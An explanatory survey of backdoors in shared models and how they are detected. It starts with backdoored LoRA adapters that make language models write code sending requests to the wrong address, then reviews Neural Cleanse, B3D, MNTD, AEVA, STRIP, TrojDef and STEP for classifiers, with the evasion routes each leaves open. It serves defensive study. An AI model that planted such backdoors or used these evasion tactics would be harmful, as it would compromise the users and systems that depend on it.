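Adapters suit attackers. According to Liu, Zhong and colleagues in *LoRATK*, people are wary of a whole language model from an unknown publisher but more willing to try an unknown adapter, because trying one takes almost no effort. In November 2026 the security company CrowdStrike published a two-stage check for backdoored adapters in *Supply Chain Risk from Backdoored LoRA Models*. The check first works out which words each part of the adapter's weight change makes the model more likely to write. If the result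 looks suspicious, it searches for a trigger using the probabilities the model gives to possible next words.

That summary of CrowdStrike's method comes from *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (Bulut, 2026), which also shows how hard adapters can be to judge from their weights. Bulut trained adapters for Gemma 3 270M, a small Google model, so that a trigger made the model write code that sent web requests to the wrong address. A language model then read a one-page summary of each adapter's weight changes and flagged none of the 48 backdoored adapters.

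Running the model worked much better. Bulut gave six ordinary tasks to the original model and to the adapted one, and listed the words that the adapter had made more likely. With this list, the same reviewer flagged 41 of the 48 backdoored adapters and one of 48 clean ones. The test does not require knowing the trigger, because the backdoor slightly changed the model's predictions even when the trigger was absent. It requires a trusted copy of the original model, but anyone who uses an adapter needs the original model anyway. Bulut did not test attackers who try to evade the comparison, for example by training the adapter to match the original model's predictions on ordinary tasks.

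### Whether real attackers have used weights

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no confirmed public case of a real attacker planting a backdoor in the learned weights of a shared model or adapter. The malicious uploads described above all used ordinary code or altered templates. Articles about the danger tend to make this unclear. Red Hat (2026) calls backdoored adapters "not a theoretical risk", but its evidence is a demonstration in which an AI agent secretly passes made-up data to a file on the same computer. The article also promotes Red Hat's own security products. Tanveer draws a comparison with the 2024 attack on xz Utils, which is conventional software.

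One explanation is that attackers have easier options, so planting a backdoor in weights is not worth the effort for most criminals. The Qwen2 attacker needed only a script and a misleading name, and earned money as soon as someone loaded it. An attacker who plants a backdoor in weights has to produce a model that people want to use, then wait for someone to deploy it where the trigger will appear and the output will matter.

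It may become a better one as people let AI agents run the code they write. Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Trained to betray* that poisoned models can lead coding agents to run an attacker's code. It is also not always hard to find users for an altered model. In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues count more than 9,000 models on Hugging Face with "abliterated" in their names, meaning that their weights have been changed to stop them refusing requests. Individuals uploaded most of them, and some have millions of downloads. Comparing such a model with the original would show that the weights differ, but this is expected even without a backdoor. Mir2k's most popular malicious model had "abliterated" in its name, so at least one attacker has already exploited the demand for these models.

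People don't routinely look for backdoors in model weights, so the lack of known cases is only limited reassurance. Düzgün's scan covered templates and appended programs, and the hub's scanners look for malware. Some of the known attacks were discovered through the attackers' mistakes. Pluto found the first wave of fake Qwen2 models because the attacker had left backup files in a test account, and the attacker JFrog reported on had published its own passwords. Mining software uses a lot of computing power, which an administrator may notice, but a backdoor in the weights might produce a single bad line of code, which the victim could easily mistake for an ordinary error.

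In *Lazare, veni foras*, Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026) report one of the few checks of public weights. They asked two AI models to audit 103 unedited public models and 114 models in which the researchers had planted backdoors. Claude Opus 5.5 judged 96 of the public models clean and flagged two. GPT-6 Astra flagged one and gave no verdict on the other 102. These results are weak evidence of whether public models contain backdoors. The researchers used the public models as their clean examples, so they counted any flag as an error. Opus 5.5 also judged 47 of the 114 backdoored models clean.

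Companies including Microsoft (2026) are developing scanners for weights, but false alarms make it hard to scan a whole hub. Zeng and colleagues' detector caught 32 of 35 backdoored models and wrongly flagged three of 31 public ones. At that rate, scanning one model from each of the 180,000 GGUF repositories would produce about 17,000 false alarms, and someone would have to investigate each one without knowing the trigger.

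## Neural Cleanse and B3D, which reconstruct a trigger with and without gradients

Some scanners that flag a model also produce a candidate trigger that an investigator can test. They use trigger inversion, which searches for an input pattern that would act as a trigger, without knowing the real one. *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) introduced the best-known version, which uses gradients and so requires the model's weights. *Black-box Detection of Backdoor Attacks with Limited Information and Data* (Dong, Yang and colleagues, 2021) presented B3D, which solves nearly the same problem using only the model's output probabilities. Comparing the two methods shows how much gradients help.

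### Searching for a small mask

Making a clean classifier label every traffic sign "Turn Left" takes a large change to each image, but if the classifier has a backdoor with that target, adding a small green square is enough. Neural Cleanse therefore estimates the smallest change that makes the classifier assign images from all other classes to a given class, and looks for a class that needs an unusually small change.

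The change has two parts. The pattern Δ gives a colour for every pixel, and the mask m gives every pixel a number between 0 and 1. An image x becomes

x′ = (1 − m)·x + m·Δ

Where the mask is 0, the original pixel stays, and where it is 1, the pattern replaces it. The same mask and pattern apply to every image. For each class t, the defender looks for the mask and pattern that minimise

L(x′, t, θ) + λ·|m|

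over a set of clean images. L is the same loss as in the attacker's training objective, |m| is the sum of the mask's values, and λ sets how heavily size counts. The attacker fixed the trigger and adjusted the weights θ. The defender keeps θ fixed and adjusts the trigger.

The search for one class goes like this:

1. Start with an arbitrary mask and pattern, and apply them to a batch of clean images.
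2. Run the model and measure the loss towards class t.
3. Use a backward pass to compute how each number in the mask and pattern affects the total, and change them all slightly in the direction that lowers it.
4. Adjust λ to keep the mask small while still sending more than 99% of the images to class t.
5. Repeat until the mask settles, and record its size.

For a 32-by-32 colour image, the third step adjusts 4,096 numbers at once, 1,024 in the mask and 3,072 in the pattern. The mask can take any value between 0 and 1 because a gradient can't be computed for a value that can only be 0 or 1.

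### Finding the class that is too easy to reach

The defender now has one mask size for each class. Suppose the sizes for ten classes are 90, 95, 97, 98, 100, 102, 103, 105, 110 and 20. The median is 99. The distances from the median are 9, 4, 2, 1, 1, 3, 4, 6, 11 and 79, and the median of these distances is 4. Multiplying by 1.4826 gives 5.93, which estimates their standard deviation if the sizes follow a bell curve. The last class is 79 below the median, so its anomaly index is 79 divided by 5.93, or about 13. Neural Cleanse flags any class with a small mask and an index above 2, so it flags this one. The next smallest mask, 90, has an index of 1.5.

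The mean and standard deviation would work less well, because an outlier distorts both. In this example, the mask of size 20 is only 2.9 standard deviations below the mean.

Wang and colleagues tested six backdoored models. Four of them recognised digits, traffic signs or faces, and their trigger was a white square covering about 1% of the image. The other two were face recognisers that Liu, Ma and colleagues had backdoored, with triggers covering 7% of the image. The index was above 3 for all six models and below 2 for clean versions of the same models.

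In a model that recognises 1,283 faces, Neural Cleanse flagged the backdoor's target class but also 23 others. The extra flags are hard to explain by chance, because no class in the clean version of the model passed the threshold. Dong and colleagues also found extra classes flagged in many of their backdoored models, and suspect that poisoning interferes with classes other than the target.

The reconstructed triggers set off the backdoor on more than 97.5% of images. In the four models with white squares, they appeared in the same place as the originals and looked roughly similar. In the other two, they appeared elsewhere, and their masks were about 6 and 11 times smaller than the originals. The search had found an easier way to set off the backdoor than the one the attacker used. So an investigator can't assume that a reconstructed pattern will match the one on a real sign or face.

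The search took 14.6 seconds per class on one graphics card for the model that recognises 1,283 faces, or 5.2 hours in total. For the two largest models, which recognise 2,622 faces each, a full search could take up to 17 days. Wang and colleagues saved time by stopping each search after about ten steps, when the ranking of classes by mask size was mostly stable. They then completed the search only for the 100 most suspicious classes and 100 random ones for comparison. For the model with 1,283 faces, this cut the total to 1.3 hours, and Neural Cleanse still found the backdoor.

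### Estimating gradients from queries

A defender without the weights can't run a backward pass, but can still score a candidate trigger, because the loss depends only on the model's output probabilities. B3D tries many random variations of a trigger and moves towards those that score well.

B3D's mask is strictly on or off. For each pixel, the method keeps a probability q that the mask covers it. At each step, it draws k random masks m₁ to mₖ from these probabilities and measures the objective F, which is the loss plus the size penalty, for each one. The estimated gradient for the mask is

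(1/k) Σ F(mⱼ, p)·2(mⱼ − q)

where p is the current pattern. Strictly, this is the gradient for an adjustable number s behind each probability, with q = ½(tanh s + 1). This formula keeps q between 0 and 1 whatever the value of s.

Suppose a pixel has q = 0.5, and F averages 2 when the mask covers the pixel and 3 when it does not. Covered draws contribute 2 × 2 × 0.5 = 2 on average, and uncovered draws contribute 3 × 2 × (−0.5) = −3. If half the draws are of each kind, the estimate is (2 − 3)/2 = −0.5. Raising s will therefore lower F, so B3D makes the mask more likely to cover this pixel next time. The same 50 draws give an estimate for every pixel.

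The pattern works in a similar way. B3D adds random noise εⱼ to the numbers u behind the pattern, and computes

(1/kσ) Σ F(q, g(u + σεⱼ))·εⱼ

Here g is again ½(tanh + 1), and the noise size σ is 0.1. Noise that makes the trigger worse gets a larger weight in the sum, and B3D then moves the pattern in the opposite direction.

Dong and colleagues used 50 draws for the mask and 50 for the pattern, and found similar results with anything from 20 to 100. Each step therefore takes 100 measurements, each on a whole batch of images. *Poison-then-Hide* (2026), which tests a new attack against Neural Cleanse, runs the search for 300 steps per class. For that many steps with batches of 32 images, Neural Cleanse would run 9,600 images through the model for each class, and B3D would need 960,000 queries. B3D might also need more steps because its estimates are noisier.

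### What the gradients bought

Dong and colleagues compared the two methods on 572 models that classified images from CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes), German traffic signs, or ten classes from ImageNet. Accuracy here is the share of models each method correctly judged clean or backdoored.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | Traffic signs | ImageNet, ten classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 95.0% | 100% | 96.0% |
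| B3D | 97.5% | 100% | 96.0% |
| B3D with synthetic images | 97.5% | 100% | 95.5% |

B3D did better than Neural Cleanse on CIFAR-10 because it raised fewer false alarms. Neural Cleanse wrongly flagged 8 of the 50 clean models, and B3D flagged 2. Of the 150 backdoored models, Neural Cleanse missed 2 and B3D missed 3. Dong and colleagues attribute the false alarms to Neural Cleanse's continuous mask, which can be very faint and spread over a large area. Such a mask has a small total size but looks nothing like a real trigger. The two methods therefore differ in more than their use of gradients. When Dong and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 test with a different type of network, Neural Cleanse scored 98.5% and B3D 97.0%, so neither method is clearly more accurate.

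Neural Cleanse, which uses gradients, reconstructed smaller triggers than B3D. For backdoors with a three-by-three trigger on CIFAR-10, the average mask size was 2.3 with Neural Cleanse and 3.5 with B3D. This made little difference to detection, because the outlier test only needs the target class's mask to be much smaller than the others. The main advantage of using gradients is that the search takes less computation.

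The synthetic images are for a defender who has no clean ones. For small images, Dong and colleagues started with random noise and used queries to alter it until the model assigned the same number of images to each class. Starting with random noise didn't work for ImageNet's larger images, so they used an image generator instead.

A search can also fail by getting stuck on a poor solution that no small change improves. *Pick your Poison* (2023) reports that this can make Neural Cleanse miss the patch triggers it was designed to find. Popovic and colleagues chose simulated annealing for their query-only search partly to avoid this problem. The method makes random changes to a candidate trigger and sometimes accepts a worse one, which helps it escape poor solutions. They tested their search on eight attacks and five data sets, and report better results than detectors that need more access.

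### Learning from other models, or from labels alone

*Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2019) introduces MNTD, which trains a classifier to recognise backdoored models by their outputs instead of reconstructing a trigger. The defender first trains 2,048 clean and 2,048 backdoored "shadow models" for the suspect model's task, choosing the triggers and targets at random. The defender then trains a small network to tell the two groups apart from their output probabilities on ten queries. The queries start as random noise, and training adjusts them until they separate the groups well. Adjusting them requires gradients from the shadow models, which the defender owns, but the defender only needs the suspect model's outputs on the ten queries.

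MNTD had an average AUROC of more than 0.97 across tasks involving images, speech, electricity records and film reviews. The shadow models do not have to be accurate. On CIFAR-10 they classified only 39% of images correctly, compared with 61% for the models under test, because the defender had only 2% of the training images. Even 128 shadow models of each kind gave good results. MNTD assumes that the defender's random backdoors resemble the attacker's, although Xu and colleagues report that it also detected types of attack missing from its training. The defender has to train new shadow models for every new task.

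Neural Cleanse did very badly in some of the same tests. Its AUROC was 0.54 for CIFAR-10 models with patch triggers, barely better than guessing. This seems to conflict with the results of Dong and colleagues, who used the same data set and a similar attack. But their models were much more accurate, at around 88%, and their defender had 10,000 clean images. A poor classifier may be easy to push into any class, so the backdoor's target class would not stand out. Whatever the reason, results from one collection of models may not carry over to another. TrojAI, the US government's test of model scanners, later gave developers of trigger inversion and other methods a common set of models.

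Guo, Li and Liu (2021), in *AEVA*, use only labels. Because a small change rarely alters a label, AEVA first blends each image with one from class t until the model is about to change its answer. At that point, a small random change μᵢ can tip the label either way. The method gives each change a score Sᵢ of +1 if the label becomes t and −1 if it does not, and estimates the gradient as

(1/N) Σ Sᵢ·μᵢ

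with N = 200 changes. It uses these estimates to find a small alteration that moves the image into class t. If t is a backdoor's target, the alteration tends to be concentrated on the trigger's pixels, which gives it a high peak. For other classes it is more spread out.

One image is not enough to identify a backdoored class, because 47% of the peaks for such a class fell within the range for clean classes. If images behave independently, the highest of six peaks falls within that range only about 1% of the time (0.47⁶). AEVA takes the highest peak among 40 images from each of the other classes, adds up these maximums, and applies the same outlier test as Neural Cleanse, with a threshold of 4.

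Guo and colleagues tested AEVA on 480 models for each of three data sets, and half of the models were backdoored. AEVA identified 91.7% to 96.7% of the backdoored models and 95.4% to 99.2% of the clean ones. For patch triggers on CIFAR-10, its AUROC was 0.93, compared with 0.98 for Neural Cleanse. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, AEVA scored higher, at 0.99 against 0.96.

So a defender can find small triggers without gradients or even probabilities, but this takes a great many queries. With ten classes, AEVA alters 10 × 9 × 40 = 3,600 images. Estimating the gradient once for every image takes 720,000 queries in total, and the search needs more than one estimate per image. With 200 classes, one estimate per image takes 318 million queries, which a customer who pays for each query could not afford.

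### Repair needs the weights

Once Neural Cleanse has reconstructed a trigger, the defender can train the model to ignore it, which Wang and colleagues call unlearning. They took a sample of clean training data, usually 10% of it, added the reconstructed trigger to a fifth of the images, kept the correct labels, and trained the model on the sample once. They also tried the same training without the trigger.

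| Model | Attack success before | After clean images only | After unlearning | Clean accuracy before and after unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 99.9% | 93.4% | 0.6% | 98.5%, 97.7% |
| Traffic signs | 97.4% | 95.7% | 0.1% | 96.5%, 92.9% |
| 1,283 faces | 97.2% | 95.1% | 6.7% | 97.5%, 97.9% |
| 65 faces | 97.0% | 93.3% | 6.1% | 95.7%, 97.4% |
| Liu, Ma and colleagues, square | 99.9% | 10.9% | 3.7% | 70.8%, 79.2% |
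| Liu, Ma and colleagues, watermark | 97.6% | 0% | 0% | 71.4%, 78.8% |

Training on clean images barely affected the first four backdoors, probably because those images left the trigger-detecting neurons inactive, as in Gu and colleagues' Swedish model. Adding the reconstructed trigger activates those neurons, so training can change the weights that connect them to the target. The last two backdoors were more fragile. Wang and colleagues suggest that these backdoors depended on a few specific neurons, which ordinary training could reset.

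Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018), in *Fine-Pruning*, repair a model without looking for the trigger. They run clean images through it, record the average activation of each neuron in the last convolutional layer, and remove the least active neurons first. They stop when clean accuracy has fallen by a set amount. With a limit of four percentage points, pruning cut the attack success rate from 99% to 0% in a face recogniser, from 77% to 13% in a speech recogniser and from 98% to 35% in a traffic-sign model. The success rate fell sharply only after they had removed 68% to 82% of the layer's neurons.

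An attacker who expects pruning can train the backdoor to use the same neurons as clean images. Liu and colleagues built such an attack, and it survived pruning. They therefore added fine-tuning on clean data, which changes the neurons that the backdoor shares with clean images. In the best cases, pruning and fine-tuning together reduced attack success to 0% and lowered clean accuracy by 0.4 percentage points. But when Wang and colleagues tried the method, it quickly made their traffic-sign model less accurate.

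A customer with only query access can't do either repair, but can still use a reconstructed trigger to filter inputs. Dong and colleagues add the trigger to each incoming input and compare the model's outputs before and after. The output changes completely for a clean input but hardly changes for one that already has the attacker's trigger. With triggers from B3D, this filter had an AUROC between 0.98 and 0.996. It leaves the backdoor in place and may miss inputs with a second trigger, because B3D reconstructed only one trigger when Dong and colleagues put two for the same class into one model.

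### Large, faint and selective triggers

Neural Cleanse, B3D and AEVA rely on the trigger being small. In Wang and colleagues' traffic-sign model, Neural Cleanse failed to detect the backdoor once the white square was larger than 14 by 14 pixels, or 19% of the image. The limit depends on how much an image must change before the model assigns it to a clean class. It was 18% of the image for the digit model and 39% for the model that recognises 1,283 faces. AEVA's limit was also about 14 by 14 pixels, but in a larger image, where that is 5% of the area.

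Both groups reply that people would notice a large trigger. This is fair for stickers, but a faint pattern can cover the whole image without being obvious, as in the TransTroj attack. Guo and colleagues argue that such a backdoor makes the model too sensitive to be practical. In their test, slight random noise changed the labels of 67.8% of ordinary images in models with a faint full-image trigger, compared with 0.2% in clean models. That would certainly reveal the attack, but an attacker could probably prevent it by including noisy images with correct labels in the training data.

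The published tests of "blended" triggers are less reassuring than they sound, partly because two of them used small patches. Dong and colleagues used a semi-transparent patch of three by three pixels, and Guo and colleagues used one of four by four. Xu and colleagues blended patterns into the whole image, and on CIFAR-10 Neural Cleanse had an AUROC of 0.57, compared with 0.95 for MNTD. Trigger size can't fully explain Neural Cleanse's poor score, since it did no better with small patches in that study.

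A trigger may also work only on some inputs. For example, a trigger that makes a classifier read each digit as the next one sends only threes to class 4. No small mask will then push images of every class to class 4, so the search finds nothing unusual. Wang and colleagues suggest searching every pair of source and target classes separately. They detected a backdoor in a digit classifier this way, but the 1,283-face model has 1.6 million such pairs, which would take about nine months to search at 14.6 seconds each.

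The outlier test also fails if the attacker targets many classes, because small masks then stop being unusual. For traffic signs, Neural Cleanse began to fail when more than 8 of the 43 classes had backdoors. But the reconstructed triggers were still correct, so a cautious defender could skip the outlier test and make the model unlearn the reconstructed trigger for every class. When Wang and colleagues did this to a model with backdoors for all 43 classes, the average attack success rate fell to 2.8%.

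False triggers are also a problem. *Pick your Poison* describes patterns that Neural Cleanse found for classes with no backdoor and that worked almost perfectly as triggers. One of them, for the class "airplane", looked like an airplane. These patterns are universal adversarial perturbations, not backdoors, though unlearning them may still make the model more robust.

Jia and colleagues tested Neural Cleanse on classifiers that reused their backdoored image encoder. The anomaly index was below 2 every time, so Neural Cleanse missed all of the backdoors. It could not scan the encoder directly because an encoder has no classes to search.

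### What each method needs

| Method | Access | Clean data | Work per suspect model | Effect of more classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | weights and gradients | labelled images; half of a test set was enough | 14.6 seconds per class for a small face model | one more search per class |
| B3D | output probabilities | 500 to 12,630 images in the tests, or synthetic ones | 100 measurements per step, each on a batch of images | one more search per class |
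| MNTD | output probabilities | 2% of the training set | ten queries, after training up to 4,096 shadow models for the task | no extra queries |
| AEVA | labels | 40 images per class | at least 720,000 queries for ten classes | queries grow with the square of the number |
| Fine-Pruning | weights and activations | a labelled validation set | runs on clean images, then a short fine-tuning | no extra searches |

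The outlier test works only with more than two classes, so Neural Cleanse can't use it to scan a spam filter or any other binary classifier. With two classes, both mask sizes are equally far from the median, so the anomaly index is always 0.67, which is below the threshold. Dong and colleagues found the test unreliable even with ten classes and added a rule that flags any mask smaller than a quarter of the median.

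Neural Cleanse suits someone who has downloaded an image classifier with a few dozen classes, because it can run overnight and includes a method for repairing a backdoored model. A marketplace that checks many models for the same task would do better with MNTD, because it can train the shadow models once and use them for every upload. Chatbots need a different approach because they have no fixed list of classes to search. BAIT, a later scanner for language models, looks for the attacker's target text instead of the trigger.

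## STRIP and TrojDef, which filter inputs by their outputs

Scanners such as Neural Cleanse and B3D try to work out a trigger before anyone uses the model. An input filter runs while the model is in use, when an attacker must send the real trigger to activate the backdoor. The defender still doesn't know which inputs contain the trigger, so the filter disturbs each input, for instance by adding noise, and checks how this affects the model's prediction.

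The prediction for a clean traffic sign depends on its shape, colours and symbols, so enough disturbance will change it. But if the sign has the green square, the prediction depends almost entirely on the square, and the model keeps predicting "Turn Left" as long as the square stays recognisable, whatever happens to the rest of the image. The attacker wanted the trigger to work on every sign, but this also makes the trigger detectable.

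### Blending images in STRIP

*STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) blended each incoming image with each of N clean images drawn at random from a held-back set. In one example, a small square made a digit classifier answer 7. When a clean 8 was blended with a 5, a 3, a 0 and a 7, the model's answers varied. When the square was added to the 8 and the blending repeated, the model answered 7 every time.

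STRIP measures this with entropy. If yₙᵢ is the probability that the model gives to class i for the nth blend, the score is

H = −(1/N) Σₙ Σᵢ yₙᵢ log₂ yₙᵢ

The score is 0 if the model is certain about every blend. With ten classes, it reaches its maximum of 3.32 when the model gives every class the same probability for every blend. STRIP flags an input when the score falls below a threshold.

This formula measures the model's uncertainty about each blend, not whether its predictions agree across blends. If the model classifies four blends with complete certainty, the score is 0 whether it predicts 5, 3, 0 and 7 or predicts 7 every time. STRIP therefore needs the model to be uncertain about clean blends. It often is, because a blend shows two things at once, but a very confident model could give clean blends low scores too.

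Gao and colleagues fitted a normal curve to the scores of clean images and set the threshold at the point below which 1% of the curve lies. For one model trained on CIFAR-10, the clean scores had a mean of 0.97 and a standard deviation of 0.30, so the threshold was about 0.97 − 2.33 × 0.30 = 0.27. With thresholds set this way and 100 blends per image, STRIP detected every triggered image in tests on CIFAR-10 and German traffic signs. For digits with the square trigger, it missed 1.85%.

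Large triggers, which defeat Neural Cleanse, caused STRIP less trouble. Gao and colleagues overlaid a 70% transparent picture of Hello Kitty on the whole image, and STRIP could still separate clean and triggered images perfectly. But the margin was tiny, with a lowest clean score of 0.0035 and a highest triggered score of 0.0024.

Gao and colleagues acknowledge that STRIP is not effective against triggers that work only on some classes. They built a CIFAR-10 model whose trigger succeeded on 98.2% of images from seven chosen classes, but on only 12.4% of trucks. Blending a cat image containing the trigger with a truck image may therefore switch the backdoor off and make the input look clean.

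An attacker can also train the model to evade the filter. Gao and colleagues tried this by blending triggered training images with clean ones and giving the blends random labels. The trigger still worked 99.95% of the time, and clean and triggered images had similar scores. However, the clean scores were all above 3, compared with an average of 1.11 for an ordinary backdoored model with the same trigger, so a careful defender would notice something wrong. An attacker might get more ordinary scores by labelling each blend with the class of its clean image, but Gao and colleagues did not test this.

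### Counting labels in TrojDef

TrojDef, by Liu and colleagues, adds random noise to inputs instead of blending them, and counts labels instead of measuring entropy. The filter makes m noisy copies of an input and records the model's label for each. It then computes the share of copies with the most common label (p₁), the share with the second most common label (p₂), and the difference δ = p₁ − p₂.

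Suppose the model labels six copies 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 and 2. Then p₁ is 3/6, p₂ is 2/6 and δ is 1/6. If it gives all six the same label, p₁ is 1, p₂ is 0 and δ is 1. But six copies are too few for a reliable judgement, because even when all six agree, the 95% confidence interval for the true p₁ runs from 54% to 100%.

The filter turns δ into a score between 0 and 1, which Liu and colleagues call the prediction confidence bound:

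L = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ), where d = α[(p₁ − p₂)σ − β]

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, so agreement counts for more when the noise is stronger. The defender tunes the constants α and β on clean images. For example, with σ = 0.2, α = 50 and β = 0.1, the mixed labels above give a score of 0.03 and the identical labels give 0.99. The defender scores a set of clean images, sets a threshold that only 1% of them should exceed, and blocks any later input that scores higher.

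The sigmoid, the S-shaped function that produces L, keeps inputs in the same order. If the defender set the threshold at the 99th percentile of the clean scores, the filter would therefore block the same inputs with or without the sigmoid. The sigmoid helps when the defender instead fits a curve to a limited number of clean scores. Clean and triggered inputs can have similar scores before the transformation, and spreading them out makes an error in the fit less harmful.

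How TrojDef adds noise matters far more. Noise across the whole image can destroy the trigger, so TrojDef adds noise only to the blue channel, in a square of random size and position. It also uses weaker noise on brighter images. The filter missed every triggered image in 18 of 21 tests when Liu and colleagues spread the noise over the whole blue channel, and in 12 of the 21 when they kept the strength of the noise fixed.

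They chose blue partly because earlier work found that changes to this channel affect predictions least. But they also compared these options on triggered images, which a real defender does not have, so someone protecting a new kind of model would not know whether the same settings still worked.

### A theorem about noise

Liu and colleagues also offer a theorem, which assumes a perfect attacker whose model labels every clean image correctly and every triggered image as the target. It also assumes that the defender knows the distribution of pixel values in the training images and can make infinitely many noisy copies. According to the theorem, δ is then 1 for every triggered input and less than 1 for every clean one.

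Write x for a clean image, t for the trigger and D for the distribution of pixel values. The noise follows D, except that its mean is lower by x. The proof goes like this:

1. The attacker trained the model to give the target for x + t, where x can be any training image. Pixel values in x come from D, so the model also gives the target for t + η, where η is random noise from D.
2. Adding the shifted noise to a triggered input x + t cancels x and leaves t + η. The model therefore gives the target for every copy, and δ is 1.
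3. Adding the shifted noise to a clean input x leaves only η. If δ were 1 here too, the model would give one label to all noise from D. It would then give that label to every training image, which contradicts the assumption that it labels them correctly.

The proof fails because it treats random noise as if it were a training image. The pixels of a photograph depend on one another. Independent random pixels with the right range of values look like television static, and a model can classify photographs perfectly without learning anything about static. A trigger may have no effect on static, so step 1 does not follow. The model may also label all static "Stop" and still classify every real sign correctly, so step 3 yields no contradiction. In that case δ would be 1 for every clean input.

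Making D a distribution over whole images, so that η is a randomly chosen training image, would repair those two steps but not step 2. To lower the mean of the noise by x, the defender has to know what the image looks like without the trigger. The defender receives x + t, and would not need the filter if they could separate the two. Otherwise, they can only subtract all of it, which removes the trigger as well.

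Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem's conditions are hard to meet. The theorem also assumes noise that wipes out the original image, whereas the filter they tested adds zero-mean noise to part of one colour channel. The experiments are therefore the only real evidence for TrojDef.

### From no misses to nothing but misses

Liu and colleagues compared the two filters on models supplied by Gao and colleagues, on models trained from scratch, and on versions of ResNet-50, a widely used 50-layer image classifier. Someone else had already trained the ResNet-50 on ImageNet, and Liu and colleagues added the backdoor by retraining it on poisoned data. The table gives each filter's false acceptance rate when its threshold allows 1% false rejections.

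| Model | Trigger | Attack success | STRIP | TrojDef |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' CIFAR-10 models | face, watermark | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| New CIFAR-10 models | four triggers | 99.3–100% | 0–1.1% | 0–0.15% |
| New traffic-sign models | four triggers | 100% | 100% | 0–0.05% |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | face | 99.3% | 100% | 0% |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | watermark, star | 99.6–99.9% | 0% | 0% |
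| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | bottle | 89.5% | 24.5% | 19.5% |
| ResNet-50, traffic signs | face, watermark, star | 98.0–99.95% | 100% | 0% |
| ResNet-50, traffic signs | bottle | 99.8% | 0% | 0.05% |
| ResNet-50, 200 bird species | face | 99.1% | 100% | 1.2% |
| ResNet-50, 200 bird species | watermark | 99.9% | 3.6% | 0% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | face | 27.7% | 80.2% | 51.5% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | watermark | 42.8% | 81.0% | 45.4% |

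STRIP's results are strange. It misses every triggered image on the new traffic-sign models, although Gao and colleagues had reported no misses among 2,000 triggered traffic signs. Liu and colleagues wrongly say that STRIP's creators had not tested it on this data set. They suggest that the new models are more sensitive to disturbance, so that clean and triggered images have similar entropy. But overlapping scores would normally let only some triggered images through. On one CIFAR-10 model, STRIP missed 0% of triggered images at a false rejection rate of 1%, and 100% at a rate of 0.75%.

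A negative threshold would explain this better. If a confident model's clean scores have a mean of 0.10 and a standard deviation of 0.05, the fitted threshold is 0.10 − 2.33 × 0.05, or about −0.02. Entropy is never negative, so the filter would block nothing. Gao and colleagues had this problem with a digit model when they set a very low false rejection rate. Liu and colleagues do not report their thresholds, so this explanation is only a guess. If it is right, a defender would have noticed that the filter never rejected anything, and could have set the threshold from the lowest 1% of actual clean scores instead of a fitted curve.

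Liu and colleagues also retrained a digit model with different learning rates, batch sizes and training lengths. STRIP's false acceptance rate varied from 0.1% to 20%, while TrojDef's stayed at 0%. Liu and colleagues attribute STRIP's variation to the settings, but one combination matched the one Gao and colleagues had published. Gao and colleagues reported a false acceptance rate of 0% for this trigger, while Liu and colleagues found 17%. Either STRIP's accuracy varies between models trained with the same settings, or the two groups ran the filter differently.

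TrojDef was much more consistent, but it missed 19.5% of images with the bottle trigger on one reused ResNet-50. Liu and colleagues plausibly suggest that brief retraining builds the backdoor out of features the model already has, which makes the trigger less stable under noise, and that long training on ImageNet makes the model confident about clean images even when they are noisy. This weakness matters because people who reuse models often start from a network like this one.

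The ImageNet results are harder to interpret because the face trigger worked on only 27.7% of images, while the false acceptance rate counts every image that contains it. The 51.5% of triggered images that got past TrojDef could include all of the successful attacks or none of them. Gao and colleagues found that, on a small CIFAR-10 network, most of the triggered images STRIP missed no longer fooled the model.

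Faint triggers spread over the whole image defeat TrojDef. With a Hello Kitty overlay at 90% transparency, TrojDef missed 91.4% of triggered images on one model and 95.8% on another. Noise anywhere in the image disturbs such a trigger, so the model's predictions for triggered images are no more stable than those for clean images.

### Triggers that break easily

An attacker against a speech model can use the echo of a particular room as the trigger. Mixing the recording with another can hide the echo, so a filter like STRIP may fail to detect the attack. In STEP, Wang and colleagues use the trigger's fragility as the basis for a second test.

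STEP mixes the input with other recordings in three proportions, five times each, and notes how often the label changes. It also applies 11 milder changes, such as background noise, different echo or a small change in speed. These leave the speaker and the words recognisable, so a clean recording should usually keep its label. If a recording contains a strong trigger, it keeps its label even after mixing that would change a clean recording's label. If the trigger is fragile, even the milder changes alter the label. Two detectors, trained only on clean recordings, score how unusual each pattern of label changes is, and STEP combines the two scores.

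Wang and colleagues tested seven attacks on a model that identifies speakers. The table gives the AUROC for three of them.

| Filter | Pure tone | Emotional voice | Room echo |
|---|---|---|---|
| STRIP | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| STEP, mixing only | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| STEP, mild changes only | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| STEP | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.96 |

Averaged over all seven attacks, STEP had an AUROC of 0.98, compared with 0.90 for STRIP. With thresholds set so that false acceptances and false rejections were equally common, STRIP's error rate was 13.5% and STEP's was 4.5%, which would still mean a lot of false alarms for a busy service. Wang and colleagues also played triggered recordings through a loudspeaker and captured them on three phones, and STEP flagged every recording that activated the backdoor. On two other types of network, trained to recognise spoken commands, STEP's average AUROC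 fell to about 0.92.

A filter designed for images may fail on sound if the model's preprocessing cancels the filter's change to the input. *SCALE-UP* (2023) introduced a filter that increases an image's pixel values and checks whether the label stays the same. For sound, Wang and colleagues raised the volume instead, and SCALE-UP did no better than chance because their model adjusted every recording to a standard volume. On a speech model without this step, SCALE-UP had an AUROC above 0.98.

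Wang and colleagues did not test an attacker who knows about STEP. They argue that evading both tests would be difficult, because a trigger that survives mild changes has to be prominent, and a prominent trigger will also survive mixing. This overlooks attacks that use training to change how the model responds to blended inputs, while leaving the trigger the same. Gao and colleagues attacked STRIP this way, and a similar attack might work against STEP.

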